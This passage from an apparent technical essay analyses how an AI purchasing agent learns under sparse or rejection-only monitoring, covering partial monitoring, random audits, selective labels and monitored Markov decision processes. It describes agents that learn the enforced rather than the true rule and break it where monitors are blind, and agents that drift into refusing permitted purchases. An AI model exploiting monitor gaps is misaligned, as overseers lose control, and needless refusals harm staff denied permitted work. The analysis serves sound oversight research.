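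Lattimore and Szepesvári work out the same thresholds for a spam filter that learns a message's true label only by answering "don't know". In their game, the √n rate also holds at exactly c = ½, where asking can tie with the other actions but never beat them. If asking carries no penalty, the filter has no regret because it can ask about every message.

A more serious violation makes more expensive questions worthwhile. If a violation costs C and a missed purchase costs B, as before, asking is sometimes the best action when

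c < BC / (B + C).

With B = 1 and C = 9, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9. It stays below B however bad a violation is, because the agent can always refrain and lose at most B.

A company could therefore improve the agent's rate of learning by lowering c, the loss from each question, for example with a one-click reply. But the √n rate doesn't limit the number of questions. If c is 0.4 and the rule forbids half of all subscriptions, an agent with no regret asks the manager 10,000 times and loses 4,000. The model also assumes that c stays fixed and that the manager always answers correctly, which is unrealistic for someone who gets 10,000 questions.

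### Random audits at a known rate

An overseer can also make the game learnable without answering any questions. Suppose the company audits each subscription with probability d and flags it if the audit finds a violation. If the audit finds no violation, the company says nothing. The three possible outcomes are the same as with the blind spot, but now the violations that go unwatched are random, and the company tells the agent d.

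The agent can recover the loss difference by scoring silence as −1 and a flag as (2 − d)/d. A permitted purchase always scores −1, as it should. A forbidden one scores, on average,

d × (2 − d)/d − (1 − d) = 1,

which is also correct. If d is 0.05, each flag counts as 39. For every flag there are on average 19 violations that drew no flag, and the agent has wrongly scored each of them as −1. A weight of 39 cancels those 19 errors and leaves 20, or +1 for each of the 20 violations.

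The weights work on average but not in every case, so they don't meet the original definition of observability. They are still enough, because knowing d leaves only the mixtures of outcomes in which the company audits a fraction d of the violations. Kirschner and colleagues prove the four-way classification for games with this kind of constraint when the outcomes come from a fixed distribution. By their definition, the audited game is locally observable, so the rate returns to √n.

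Suppose the agent buys 1,000 subscriptions and gets 5 flags, with d = 0.05. The total score is 5 × 39 − 995 = −800, so buying has cost about 0.8 less per round than refraining would have. Dividing the flag rate by d, as before, gives an estimated violation rate of 10%. Its standard error is

√(0.005 × 0.995 / 1,000) / 0.05 ≈ 0.045,

or about 4.5 percentage points. The true rate could easily be 3% or 18%. That is precise enough to show that buying is better than refraining when both errors cost the same, but not when a violation costs nine times as much, because the agent should then stop buying at a violation rate of 10%. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 20,000 purchases.

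Announcing clean audits would help only a little here. The agent would then know that about 50 of its purchases had been audited and that 5 had failed, which gives the same estimate of 10% with a standard error of 4.2 points instead of 4.5. When violations are rare and the agent knows d, it can already work out roughly how many audits came back clean. Announcing clean audits would be much more useful if the agent didn't know d, because it would reveal how often the company audits.

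Sparse audits increase the constant factor in the regret. When v is close to a half, an agent with d = 0.05 needs about 39 times as many purchases as one with a perfect monitor to estimate v equally well. By the earlier trade-off, this multiplies regret by about √39, or 6.2, so the 100 in the table becomes about 620, which is more than the 464 for a hard game. If the omitted constants were otherwise equal, regret in the audited game would fall below that in the hard game only after about 59,000 rounds.

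Whether audits are random matters more to the agent's learning than how many there are. If a monitor catches 95% of violations but always misses the same 5%, the agent can't learn about that 5%. Random audits of 5% of all purchases eventually reveal the violation rate of every kind of purchase the agent can distinguish and keeps making, though the monitor prevents far more harm in the meantime. A company can get both benefits by keeping its usual monitor and auditing a small random sample of the purchases that the monitor doesn't flag.

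Suppose the monitor flags 20 of 1,000 purchases, and an auditor checks 50 of the other 980 at random and finds 4 violations. That suggests about 8% of the unflagged purchases, or 78, were violations, so the monitor caught about 20 of 98. The agent can therefore estimate a detection rate of about 0.2, which it couldn't do from flags alone. The estimate is rough because the auditor checked only 50 purchases, and rates from 0.15 to 0.33 are within one standard error.

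### An algorithm that decides when to stop asking

The classification says what is possible but not how to achieve it. Bartók, Zolghadr and Szepesvári (2012), in *An adaptive algorithm for finite stochastic partial monitoring*, describe an algorithm called CBP that works in every game that isn't hopeless, provided that the outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution. For subscriptions with questions at c = 0.6, it would go roughly as follows:

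1. Take each action once.
2. For each pair of neighbours, estimate the loss difference from the signals so far. If the manager has answered 150 questions and said "forbidden" 45 times, the estimate for buying minus refraining is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.
3. Calculate a margin of error. After t rounds and m questions it is about √(ln t / m), or 0.21 after 1,000 rounds and 150 questions.
4. If the estimate is larger than the margin, treat the comparison as settled and drop every action that can no longer be best. Here 0.4 exceeds 0.21, so the agent drops refraining. If the manager had said "forbidden" 60 times, the estimate would be −0.2 and the question would stay open.
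5. While a comparison is open, keep the actions that provide information about it. If such an action can't itself be best, use it only about t^(2/3) times, up to a logarithmic factor.
6. Of the actions still available, take the one whose signals would reduce the remaining uncertainty most.

Without the limit in step 5, the agent could keep asking questions indefinitely, at 0.6 each, even though the answers make no difference. This would happen if the rule forbids exactly half of all subscriptions, because buying and refraining are then equally good and the comparison never settles.

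CBP's regret grows like √n in easy games and n^(2/3) in hard ones, up to logarithms. It also grows like √n in a hard game if the true mixture of outcomes stays away from the borders that cause the difficulty, where the choice between actions is close. For many kinds of purchase, the choice won't be close. For example, if the rule forbids only 10% of subscriptions, the loss difference is −0.8 and about 15 questions are enough to settle the comparison, even over 10,000 rounds.

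Bartók and colleagues tested this on a pricing game in which a seller learns only whether a customer bought, not what the customer would have paid. CBP did much better than the older algorithm FeedExp3 when the customers' behaviour was far from the difficult borders, and slightly worse when it was close to them.

The method in *Exploration by Optimisation* doesn't require outcomes to come from a fixed distribution; an opponent may choose any sequence in advance. A standard learning rule first assigns a probability to each action. The algorithm then searches for different probabilities that provide more information without adding much loss. Lattimore and Szepesvári illustrate the idea with a game like the one with questions, at c = 0.25. Suppose the learning rule assigns probability 0.5 to buying, 0.4 to refraining and 0.1 to asking. The agent can move 0.4 from buying and 0.4 from refraining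 to asking. This gives it more information and also lowers its expected loss, because the probability it moves would have contributed a loss of 0.4, whatever the truth, while the added questions contribute only 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. If c were above ½, the same move would raise the loss.

### Linear games

Many real problems have too many outcomes to list in a table, so the *linear* version of the theory replaces the tables with vectors. An unknown vector describes the environment, and each action has one set of numbers that turns this vector into a loss (or reward) and another that turns it into a signal.

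Kirschner and colleagues showed that a single method, information-directed sampling, achieves nearly the best rate in every such game with finitely many actions. At each step it chooses its probabilities to minimise

(expected regret)² / (expected information gained).

Suppose only asking is informative, and the agent's cautious estimates of regret are 0.02 for buying and 0.42 for asking. This ratio is then smallest when the agent asks 5% of the time. As the agent becomes surer that buying is right, its estimate of regret for buying shrinks and it asks less often. Two popular alternatives, Thompson sampling and "optimistic" methods, choose only actions that would be best in some plausible version of the environment. When c is above ½, asking isn't best in any version, so these methods never ask.

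Their analysis also measures how well a game's signals match its losses, using an *alignment constant*. This is the largest possible ratio of a squared difference in losses to the squared difference it makes in the signals. For random audits the constant is 2/d², which is 2 for a perfect monitor (d = 1) and 800 at d = 0.05. The regret bound grows with the square root of the constant, so it is 20 times larger at d = 0.05 than for a perfect monitor. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, and the rough calculation above suggests that the actual increase is closer to sixfold.

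Kirschner and colleagues assume that the environment stays the same. In *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring*, Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi (2025) let an opponent change it every round and obtain the same √n and n^(2/3) rates. In one of their examples, the learner sees the sum of 1 − ε times the average loss of all actions and ε times the loss of the action it took. The game is easy for every ε above zero, so regret grows as √n, but it is also proportional to 1/ε, and no algorithm can do much better. As with sparse audits, a weaker signal increases the constant in the regret without changing the rate.

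But their results don't cover random audits, because they assume that the losses can vary in every direction. The audited game is learnable only because the agent can rule out most mixtures of outcomes. Di Gennaro and colleagues leave such constrained games to future work. They also note that the division into four types depends on finitely many outcomes or a linear structure. Lattimore has shown that with infinitely many outcomes, regret can grow like any power of n between ½ and 1.

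### Games with context

A purchasing agent is more useful if it can act differently on purchases of the same kind. In *contextual* partial monitoring, the learner sees features such as the price, the supplier and the department before each decision. The probability of each outcome depends on those features, and regret measures how much worse the learner does than if it always took the best action given them.

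Earlier contextual algorithms were either too slow to run or relied on simple statistical models such as logistic regression. Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation*, give the first efficient ones that work with almost any predictive model. The model estimates the probability of each outcome, and the algorithm turns the estimates into expected losses. In hard games, it usually takes the best-looking action and occasionally picks one at random. In easy games, it takes each action other than the best-looking one with probability

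1 / (k + κ × gap),

where k is the number of actions, gap is the action's extra expected loss, and κ controls how cautious the algorithm is. If the model gives a subscription an 80% chance of being forbidden, buying costs 0.6 more than refraining. With two actions and κ = 100, the agent buys it anyway 1.6% of the time. At a 55% chance, the gap is 0.1 and the agent buys about 8% of the time. The regret grows like √n in easy games and n^(2/3) in hard ones, as it does without context.

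The method for easy games was tested on a task with the structure of apple tasting. A service answers questions with a small language model or consults a larger one, whose answers it treats as correct, at a cost of 1. If it uses the small model's answer, it never finds out whether that answer was wrong. Over 12,648 yes-or-no questions, with wrong answers costing between 1.8 and 3.3, the new method had a lower average total cost than CBPSide, a contextual algorithm related to CBP. A version with a nonlinear predictive model also beat a form of Thompson sampling.

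A cruder method, which explores for a while and then commits to what it has learned, was competitive despite its worse n^(2/3) rate. Balagopalan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of questions compared with the 138 features describing each one. At the scale of a single office agent, the theoretical rate may therefore matter less than a good predictive model. However, Balagopalan and colleagues tuned every method using losses that a real service wouldn't have known.

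### Where real agents depart from the theory

In most of these results, the opponent picks the outcomes without regard to what the learner does. In Lattimore and Szepesvári's analysis, it fixes the whole sequence before the first round. But a manager may tighten the rule after a costly violation, and a reviewer may relax after weeks without one. Like the apple-tasting bounds, these guarantees don't cover an agent whose own choices change the sequence of outcomes.

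The contextual results also assume the same loss and signal matrices in every case. A forbidden $20 subscription would then be as bad as a forbidden $20,000 one, and the monitor would watch for both equally closely. Balagopalan and colleagues list context-dependent matrices as an open question. Real feedback can be richer than the subscription game allows. If denials come with written reasons, each possible reason can count as a separate signal, which may let the agent distinguish outcomes that would look the same under a bare flag.

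The assumption agents are most likely to violate is that the learner knows the matrices. Flags alone reveal neither the detection rate nor whether the agent is in the audited game or the one with a blind spot. An agent that wrongly assumes the monitor is perfect will run an algorithm that is sound for an easy game, and may keep breaking the rule indefinitely. The company can prevent this by telling the agent how often it audits and how it chooses which purchases to audit.

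## Selective labels, or mistakes that are never corrected

The company might reasonably train the purchasing agent's successor on a year's record of orders, flags and silences, but that record covers only purchases the agent chose to make. If the agent avoided refurbished laptops all year, the record can't show whether the rule permits them.

Data have *selective labels* when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) explains this with bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to return for a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. A program trained on court records therefore learns from the people judges thought safe enough to release. Judges may also notice things that never enter the file, so a released defendant and a jailed one can differ in risk even if their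 files are identical.

Lending has the same problem. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning in its microlending. When the model rejected an applicant whom a loan officer had approved, the repayment record showed who was right. When the model approved an applicant whom the officer had rejected, there was no loan and so no repayment record. The company could therefore learn from the data when an officer had been too lenient, but not when one had been too strict. D'Amour adds that a default hurts the lender, while a wrong rejection hurts the applicant. Similarly, a company is quick to notice its agent's violations, while a needless refusal mostly affects the person who wanted the laptop.

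### The ratchet

As in apple tasting, the agent gets no evidence about purchases it wrongly avoids. It keeps making the purchases it wrongly trusts, so the monitor will eventually flag them unless they fall in a blind spot. Over time, the agent's remaining mistakes are increasingly overcautious ones.

False alarms lead the agent to abandon permitted purchases. Suppose the false alarm rate f is 5%, and the agent permanently abandons any kind of purchase after its first flag. The probability that a permitted kind is never flagged in 50 orders is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077, so after 50 occasions to buy each permitted kind, the agent has abandoned about 92% of them.

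With a more accurate monitor, the agent still abandons permitted kinds of action, only more slowly. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If false alarms occurred at random at that rate, an agent with this habit would abandon 18% of permitted kinds of action after 50 occasions for each, and 87% after 500.

The agent could be slower to give up, or it could occasionally retry what it has abandoned. The table compares some policies over 50 occasions, with f at 5%. In the last two rows, the agent resumes normal buying after a retry that isn't flagged.

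| When the agent abandons a kind of purchase | Permitted kinds abandoned | Violations per forbidden kind if d = 0.8 | Violations per forbidden kind if d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first flag | 92% | 1.3 | 5 |
| After the second flag | 72% | 2.5 | 10 |
| After the third flag | 46% | 3.8 | 15 |
| After two flags in a row | 11% | 2.8 | 25 |
| After the first flag, but it retries on 1 occasion in 100 | 80% | 1.9 | 7 |
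| After the first flag, but it retries on 1 occasion in 10 | 34% | 7 | 20 |

Waiting for two flags in a row seems a worthwhile tradeoff when the monitor is good. When d is 0.2, though, a forbidden kind is seldom flagged twice in a row, and the agent commits about 25 violations. The policy also only slows the loss of permitted kinds, and the agent will still have abandoned 91% of them after 1,000 occasions.

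Retrying stops the share of abandoned kinds from rising indefinitely. At 1 retry in 10, the share levels off at 34%, but the violations never end. If d is 0.8, each forbidden kind adds about 12 more violations per 100 occasions. Apple-tasting theory suggests retrying less often the longer the agent expects to work. Retries also help only when false alarms are random. If the monitor always flags one permitted supplier, it will flag every retry, and someone other than the monitor has to correct the mistake.

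An agent using Bayes' rule would weigh silences as well as flags. Suppose it starts with a 10% suspicion that a kind of purchase is forbidden, and the monitor has d = 0.8 and f = 0.05. One flag raises the suspicion to 64%. A silence after the next order would lower it to 27%, and a second silence to 7%. But if the agent has strong reason to avoid violations, it won't place the next order, and the suspicion will stay at 64%.

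### When it makes sense to stop

Stopping for good can be the best policy given what the agent believes. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, studies a lender whose applicants all look alike and repay at an unknown rate. If the lender values later loans less than the next one, the best policy is to lend until the estimated repayment rate falls below a threshold and then stop forever. The threshold is low at first, when the lender learns most from each loan, and rises as evidence accumulates. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* also reports this pattern.

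A simplified version of the purchasing example shows how much expected future purchases affect whether the agent should try. Suppose the monitor is perfect, a kind of purchase is either always permitted or always forbidden, and the penalty for a violation is nine times the value of a permitted purchase. As before, a single purchase is then worthwhile only if it is at least 90% likely to be permitted. If the agent expects a long series of such purchases and values each one 1% less than the one before, finding that they are permitted is worth 100 purchases in total, while the penalty for a violation is still worth 9. Buying is then worthwhile at any probability above 9/109, or 8.3%. An agent that puts the probability at 5% will never buy, so it will never find out if the purchases are in fact permitted.

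Wei gets a different answer for a lender that cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future. The best policy for that lender always keeps some chance of lending, whatever the evidence so far, because a finite number of losses does not change that average.

### Hot stoves and beans

People and organisations show the same bias. Mark Twain remarked that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a hot stove again, but will never jump on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the *hot stove effect* after this remark. They showed that a learner that repeats what has worked becomes biased against alternatives that at first look worse than they are. If the first try goes badly by chance, the learner stops trying that option and never corrects its impression. If it goes well by chance, the learner tries again, and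 the later results correct the impression. The learner ends up avoiding risky and novel options, as if it disliked risk.

For the purchasing agent, the risky options would be the kinds of purchase that the monitor judges erratically. Suppose the rule permits both software and furniture, but the monitor wrongly flags 5% of software orders and 1% of furniture orders. Under the first-flag policy, the agent has a 92% chance of giving up software within 50 occasions and a 39% chance of giving up furniture.

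Denrell and March also found that learning slowly, imprecisely or with a poor memory reduces the bias but makes the learner more likely to persist with options that really are bad, which is the same trade-off as in the table. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell proves that the bias persists even when the learner keeps sampling a disliked option, only less often, and that most learners who use Bayes' rule also end up underestimating an option's value.

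Fazio, Eiser and Shook tested this with a computer game in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (2004). Eighty-eight students had to survive in a world of beans that varied in shape and number of speckles. Eating a good bean added 10 units of energy, eating a bad one removed 10, and each turn used one unit whether or not they ate. The students saw 36 different beans three times each and learned a bean's effect only if they ate it. They earned 5 cents for every unit they had left. Afterwards they sorted beans into good and bad without feedback.

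Players classified 77% of the bad beans correctly but only 61% of the good ones. During the game they learned to stop eating bad beans, while the share of good beans they ate hardly changed. In a second experiment, the game revealed each bean's effect whether or not the player ate it, and the difference in accuracy between good and bad beans disappeared.

That result points to the missing feedback as the cause, although people might also pay more attention to bad experiences. *Connectionist Simulation of Attitude Learning* (Eiser, Fazio and colleagues, 2003) ruled out that explanation by giving the task to a small neural network. The network sorted every bean correctly when it got feedback on all of them, but wrongly classed several good beans as bad when it got feedback only on those it "ate". A redesigned network that was biased towards eating learned good beans at least as well as bad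 ones.

Fazio and colleagues found an additional bias in how people generalise. Their players gave more weight to a new bean's resemblance to a known bad bean than to its resemblance to a good one. This bias can produce a *learning trap*, a false belief that stops the learner from collecting evidence against it. Suppose the rule forbids only electronics above $500, and the agent gets flags for two expensive monitors. If it concludes that all electronics are forbidden, it will never buy the $30 keyboard that would have drawn no flag.

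Missing feedback explains only part of people's reluctance to return to an option. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* compares people's choices when an option improves over time and when it gets worse. With feedback only on the option they chose, people picked the better option 44% of the time after an improvement and 67% after a decline. With feedback on both options, the figures were 52% and 64%. Full feedback roughly halved the gap, but people were still slower to notice improvements. An agent could have the same difficulty when a manager relaxes a rule without announcing it.

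### Retraining on one's own choices

Regular retraining can make the agent's mistakes worse if the training data include only purchases the agent made. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small example that also applies to purchasing.

Suppose 90% of requests are for refurbished goods and 10% for new goods, and the rule permits them all. The agent's model has a single parameter, θ, which is zero or positive. The model gives new goods a score of θ and refurbished goods a score of −θ, and the agent buys whenever the score is zero or more.

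1. The agent starts with a slight preference for new goods, so θ is a little above zero.
2. It buys only new goods, and none of those orders breaks the rule.
3. Retraining on these orders makes the model surer that new goods are fine, which means raising θ to its maximum.
4. The score for refurbished goods falls by the same amount, although the agent hasn't tried any.

If every request were labeled, the best θ would be zero, and the agent would buy everything. Instead, it becomes as confident as the model allows in a policy that refuses 90% of requests, even though all of them are permitted. Its accuracy on the purchases it makes is perfect throughout.

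The example is extreme because the two scores share a parameter. A model with a separate score for refurbished goods wouldn't become more confident that they are forbidden, but it wouldn't correct its first guess either. A large language model has far more parameters, but it also generalises from cases it has seen to cases it hasn't, and some of those generalisations could go wrong in this way.

In the example, the requests stay the same whatever the agent does, but Valdrighi and colleagues mainly study *performative prediction*, where decisions change the population they apply to. For instance, staff who learn that the agent refuses refurbished laptops may stop asking for them. Then even the requests disappear from the record, and the company may conclude that nobody wants refurbished laptops.

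### Grading a monitor by its flags

The overseer has a similar problem. Suppose a company's reviewers check all 70 flags that the monitor raised last month and find 60 of them correct. They learn how often the monitor's flags are right, but nothing about the violations it missed.

Checking a few unflagged purchases helps only if the company does the arithmetic correctly. Suppose there were 1,000 purchases, including 100 violations, and reviewers check every flagged purchase and a random tenth of the rest.

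| | All violations | All permitted purchases | Violations checked | Permitted purchases checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 890 | 4 | 89 |

Among the checked purchases, the monitor caught 60 of 64 violations, an apparent detection rate of 94%, but the true rate is 60%. Its apparent false alarm rate is about 10%, and the true rate is 1.1%. The company can correct both estimates by counting each checked purchase from the bottom row ten times.

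Doctors call this problem *verification bias*. It arises in medicine because doctors usually do a definitive test only on patients who already seem ill. The bias can distort a model as well as its evaluation. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and predict which patients would need a procedure to restore blood flow. The training patients had all undergone catheterisation, an invasive test for blocked arteries. A model's score was the chance that it ranked a random patient who had the problem above a random patient who didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored 0.74 to 0.77 among catheterised patients. For untested patients, the researchers used serious heart problems in the next 30 days as a stand-in for missed disease, and the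 models scored 0.38 to 0.48, which is worse than guessing.

Schubert and colleagues attribute this to how doctors choose whom to test. A patient with a normal-looking ECG gets the invasive test only if something else, such as severe symptoms, worries the doctor. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be a sign of disease, and a model given only the ECG wrongly learns to treat it as one in general. The effect was large for unstable angina, which often leaves no trace on an ECG. Among untested patients, 34.3% of the tenth the model scored lowest had serious heart problems within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it scored highest. Models trained on conditions that do show up on an ECG still scored about 0.7 among untested patients.

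An office could have the same problem. Suppose auditors check an ordinary $40 order only after a colleague complains about it. Most of the $40 orders they check may then be violations, and a monitor trained on their findings could learn to flag cheap, ordinary purchases. Reweighting the findings by price wouldn't help, because the complaints don't appear in the purchase data. In Schubert and colleagues' simulation, weights based only on the data available to the model also failed, while weights based on the true chance of being tested worked.

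### Filling in the missing outcomes

The most direct fix is to let some refused requests through at random. If the agent refuses 1,000 purchase requests a month, the company could have it approve 20 of them, chosen at random. If 14 turn out to be permitted, about 70% of the refusals were needless, give or take 10 percentage points. The other 6 are violations caused by the test. When some requests are more likely to be let through than others, the company divides each request's result by its chance of being let through, as with audits.

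Wrong refusals are often easier to detect in oversight than in bail or lending. No one can tell whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court, but a manager can often judge an order the agent refused to place, as in the earlier example of asking about 1 refusal in 100. The agent needs to act first only when the answer depends on what happens afterwards.

Random release works only if every case has some chance of release. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that this condition often fails. In New Hampshire, for instance, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, and no weighting of the observed cases can make up for cases that never appear in the data.

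They suggest filling such gaps with the experts' own decisions. If experts almost always refuse a certain kind of case, the learner treats refusal as correct. The method made little difference on real records from a child maltreatment hotline, where call workers seldom dismissed a type of call so consistently. It helped on partly artificial data built so that the experts' consistent decisions were correct. The method assumes that experts who agree are right, which is dangerous for an agent caught in the ratchet. If every agent in the company has abandoned refurbished laptops after a few false alarms, the learner would treat their shared mistake as correct.

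Another fix is to compare strict and lenient decision-makers. Some judges release more defendants than others, and courts often assign cases more or less at random, so the lenient judges' records contain outcomes missing from the strict judges' records. A company could do the same by assigning requests at random to a cautious agent and a bold one, then checking every purchase they make.

| Per 100 requests | Cautious agent | Bold agent |
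|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 60 | 80 |
| Violations | 3 | 9 |

If the bold agent buys everything that the cautious one would, then its 20 extra purchases account for the 6 extra violations, and 14 of the 20 requests that only the cautious agent refuses (70%) are permitted.

The 30% violation rate can't be applied to all requests. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) shows that doing so is valid exactly when, among requests that look alike in the data, the effect of the choice of agent on whether a purchase goes ahead is unrelated to how risky the request really is. Chen and colleagues consider this kind of assumption too strong for most purposes, and it can't hold here. A rate of 30% would mean 30 violations per 100 requests. The bold agent's purchases account for 9 of them, so the 20 requests that neither agent accepts would have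 to contain 21.

Without further assumptions, the company can say only that those 20 requests contain between 0 and 20 violations. The rule therefore forbids between 9% and 29% of all requests. From the cautious agent's record alone, the range would have been 3% to 43%.

Bounds like these can also show how much a company knows about an agent it hasn't yet deployed. Suppose a new agent would make 100 purchases that the current one refuses. If they are all permitted, the new agent makes 100 fewer mistakes than the current one, and if they are all forbidden, it makes 100 more, a range of 200. D'Amour describes a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that narrows such a range by combining the records of two decision-makers in a randomised trial. The resulting range is narrower than with the method Lakkaraju and colleagues had proposed, which uses only the more lenient decision-maker for comparison.

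More assumptions can narrow the range further. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, derive bounds under various limits on how far the unseen cases may differ from the seen ones. Valdrighi and colleagues assume that similar cases carry similar risks. If 2% of purchases at $400 are violations, and the rate changes by at most one percentage point for every $10, then the rate is between 0% and 7% at $450 and between 0% and 22% at $600. Valdrighi and colleagues' learner plans for the worst case within such limits. In simulated lending with 100,000 applicants a round, it performed nearly as well as a learner given every outcome. But it was given the correct limit on how fast risk changes, which can't be determined from accepted cases alone. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest estimating the limit from a small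 group of applicants accepted at random, so even this method may need some random release.

A company can sometimes choose between policies without narrowing the range. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study the *fairness-accuracy frontier*, the set of policies that can't be made fairer, or more accurate for one group, without getting worse in some other respect. To test whether the current policy could be on the frontier, they assume it was right about every case whose outcome is missing. If another policy is still more accurate for both groups and no less fair, it is better whatever the missing outcomes are.

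The test requires some good and some bad observed outcomes for every sort of case. To get a single estimate of the frontier instead of a range, Liu and colleagues need two stronger conditions. Among cases with the same recorded features, whether an outcome is missing must be unrelated to what it would have been, and every sort of case must have a real chance of being observed. An agent can meet both conditions by design if it buys a random 2% of what it would otherwise refuse. But one that always refuses refurbished laptops fails the second condition, however many other purchases it makes.

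## Whether an unobserved penalty still counts

Most learning algorithms need a number after every action, so a learning agent has less freedom than a statistician, who can leave a missing outcome blank while deciding what to assume about it. When the monitor sends nothing, the agent can record a penalty of zero or mark the penalty as unknown.

Suppose the purchasing agent can order either of two chairs. The $450 chair is worth 2 points to the company, and the $550 chair, which staff prefer, is worth 3. The limit is $500 and a violation subtracts 4 points, so the $550 chair has a net value of −1. A reviewer checks a random fifth of all orders and tells the agent afterwards which orders were checked. After 100 orders for each chair, the reviewer has checked 20 of each and flagged all 20 for the $550 chair.

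| | $450 chair | $550 chair |
|---|---|---|
| True value per order | 2 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Estimate if unchecked orders count as zero penalty | 2 | 3 − (20 × 4)/100 = 2.2 |
| Estimate from checked orders only | 2 | 3 − (20 × 4)/20 = −1 |

An agent that uses the middle row will keep buying the $550 chair. It has correctly estimated the penalty it can expect to receive, which is 4d at a detection rate of d. It therefore learns the boundary that is enforced, and will obey the limit only where d is above 0.25.

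The difference is larger if nobody ever checks the $550 chair, as with the monitor mistakenly set to $600. The first agent's estimate rises to 3, and it grows more confident with every order. The second agent has no checked orders to learn from, so it keeps its original guess about the rule, which a single audit could confirm or correct.

The second agent knows which silent orders the reviewer checked, which an agent rarely learns under rejection-only oversight. Without knowing this, it could still divide the average penalty of 0.8 by d to get 4, but someone would have to tell it d, because it can't work out d from the flags alone.

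### Rewards that exist but stay hidden

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent takes an action in its current state, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Its goal is to maximise the total reward, with later rewards counting for less. If each step reduces a reward's weight by 1%, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

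This standard description assumes that the agent sees every reward. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, drop that assumption by splitting the process in two. The *environment* has its own states and actions, and it produces a reward at every step. The *monitor* also has states, such as whether the owner of a household robot is at home, and sometimes actions, such as asking for feedback. It either shows the agent the environment reward or shows a special symbol, ⊥, that means "unobserved". The monitor can also have a reward of its own, usually a small cost for being watched. The agent's goal is to maximise

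the discounted sum of (environment reward + monitor reward),

whether or not it saw the environment reward.

If a robot spills water while its owner is out, the spill counts against it just as it would with the owner in the room. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a human supervisor who leaves. The agent stops seeing rewards, but its task is the same, because the supervisor would give the same rewards if present.

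One could instead treat the missing penalty as delayed until the owner comes home to a wet floor. Parisi and colleagues reply that the water may dry before then. The agent would also have to work out which of its many earlier actions caused the penalty. A purchasing agent would face both problems if auditors didn't review its March orders until December.

They use an example with three places, A, B and C, to show how counting an unobserved penalty as zero can mislead an agent. A round trip between B and C earns +1 and −1, for a total of zero. A round trip between A and B earns +2 and −10, for a total of −8. If the agent sees the +2 but counts the hidden −10 as zero, the trip between A and B seems to earn 2, more than the trip between B and C.

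The paper proves that an agent can learn the best policy under three conditions:

1. The agent can get from any combination of environment and monitor states to any other.
2. For every environment state and action, there is some situation in which the agent can see the reward.
3. The monitor is truthful, meaning that it shows either the true reward or ⊥.

Rejection-only oversight has trouble meeting these conditions because silence follows both permitted purchases and unchecked violations. If the agent reads silence as zero, the monitor is not truthful, since it has reported zero for a violation worth −4. If the agent reads all silence as ⊥, the monitor is truthful (apart from false alarms), but the agent never sees the reward for a permitted purchase and observes only −4s. If one software order in 100 breaks the rule for some reason the agent can't see, the average reward it observes for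 software is still −4, and it will conclude that all software is forbidden.

Sending the agent a "checked, no violation" message would solve this. Telling the agent which kinds of purchase the monitor always examines would also work, provided the monitor seldom misses violations in those purchases.

A truthful monitor must also report how bad a violation was. If the monitor in the example with A, B and C clipped every reward to between −1 and +1, both round trips would appear to total zero. Flags that only mark an action as "forbidden" have the same defect, because they don't distinguish a $510 chair from a ruinous lease.

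### What to put in the blank

Parisi and colleagues compared several ways of handling ⊥ on a grid of nine cells. The agent's reward was 1 for reaching a goal, −10 for each penalty cell it entered, and −0.2 for each step on which it was monitored. The first version had no penalty cells, and the agent could ask to be monitored at any step. The second version added penalty cells. In the third, the agent had to walk to a button to turn the monitor on or off. The best policy in every version was to reach the goal safely without being monitored, but the agent needed some monitoring to learn where the penalties were.

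| How the agent handled a hidden reward | No penalties | Penalties | Penalties and button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted it as zero | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Skipped the update | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Kept separate value estimates for environment and monitor | Best policy | Best policy | Failed |
| Predicted it from rewards seen earlier | Best policy | Best policy | Best policy |

Each method gave the same result in all 100 repetitions. The agent that counted hidden rewards as zero walked straight through the penalty cells and asked for monitoring only when it was about to collect the goal reward.

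As the second row shows, recognising that a reward is missing isn't enough. An agent that skipped updates when the reward was missing learned only about actions it took while monitored. It ended up asking for monitoring at every step, and in the version with the button it moved at random whenever the monitor was off.

The successful agent kept a table of the average reward it had observed for each environment state and action, and used that average whenever a reward was hidden. The averages did not depend on whether the monitor was on, so a −10 that the agent had seen once with the monitor on also applied when it was off. This agent learned more slowly than one that always saw the rewards, which was up to twice as fast when the rewards were noisy.

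### Finding the rewards that can be seen

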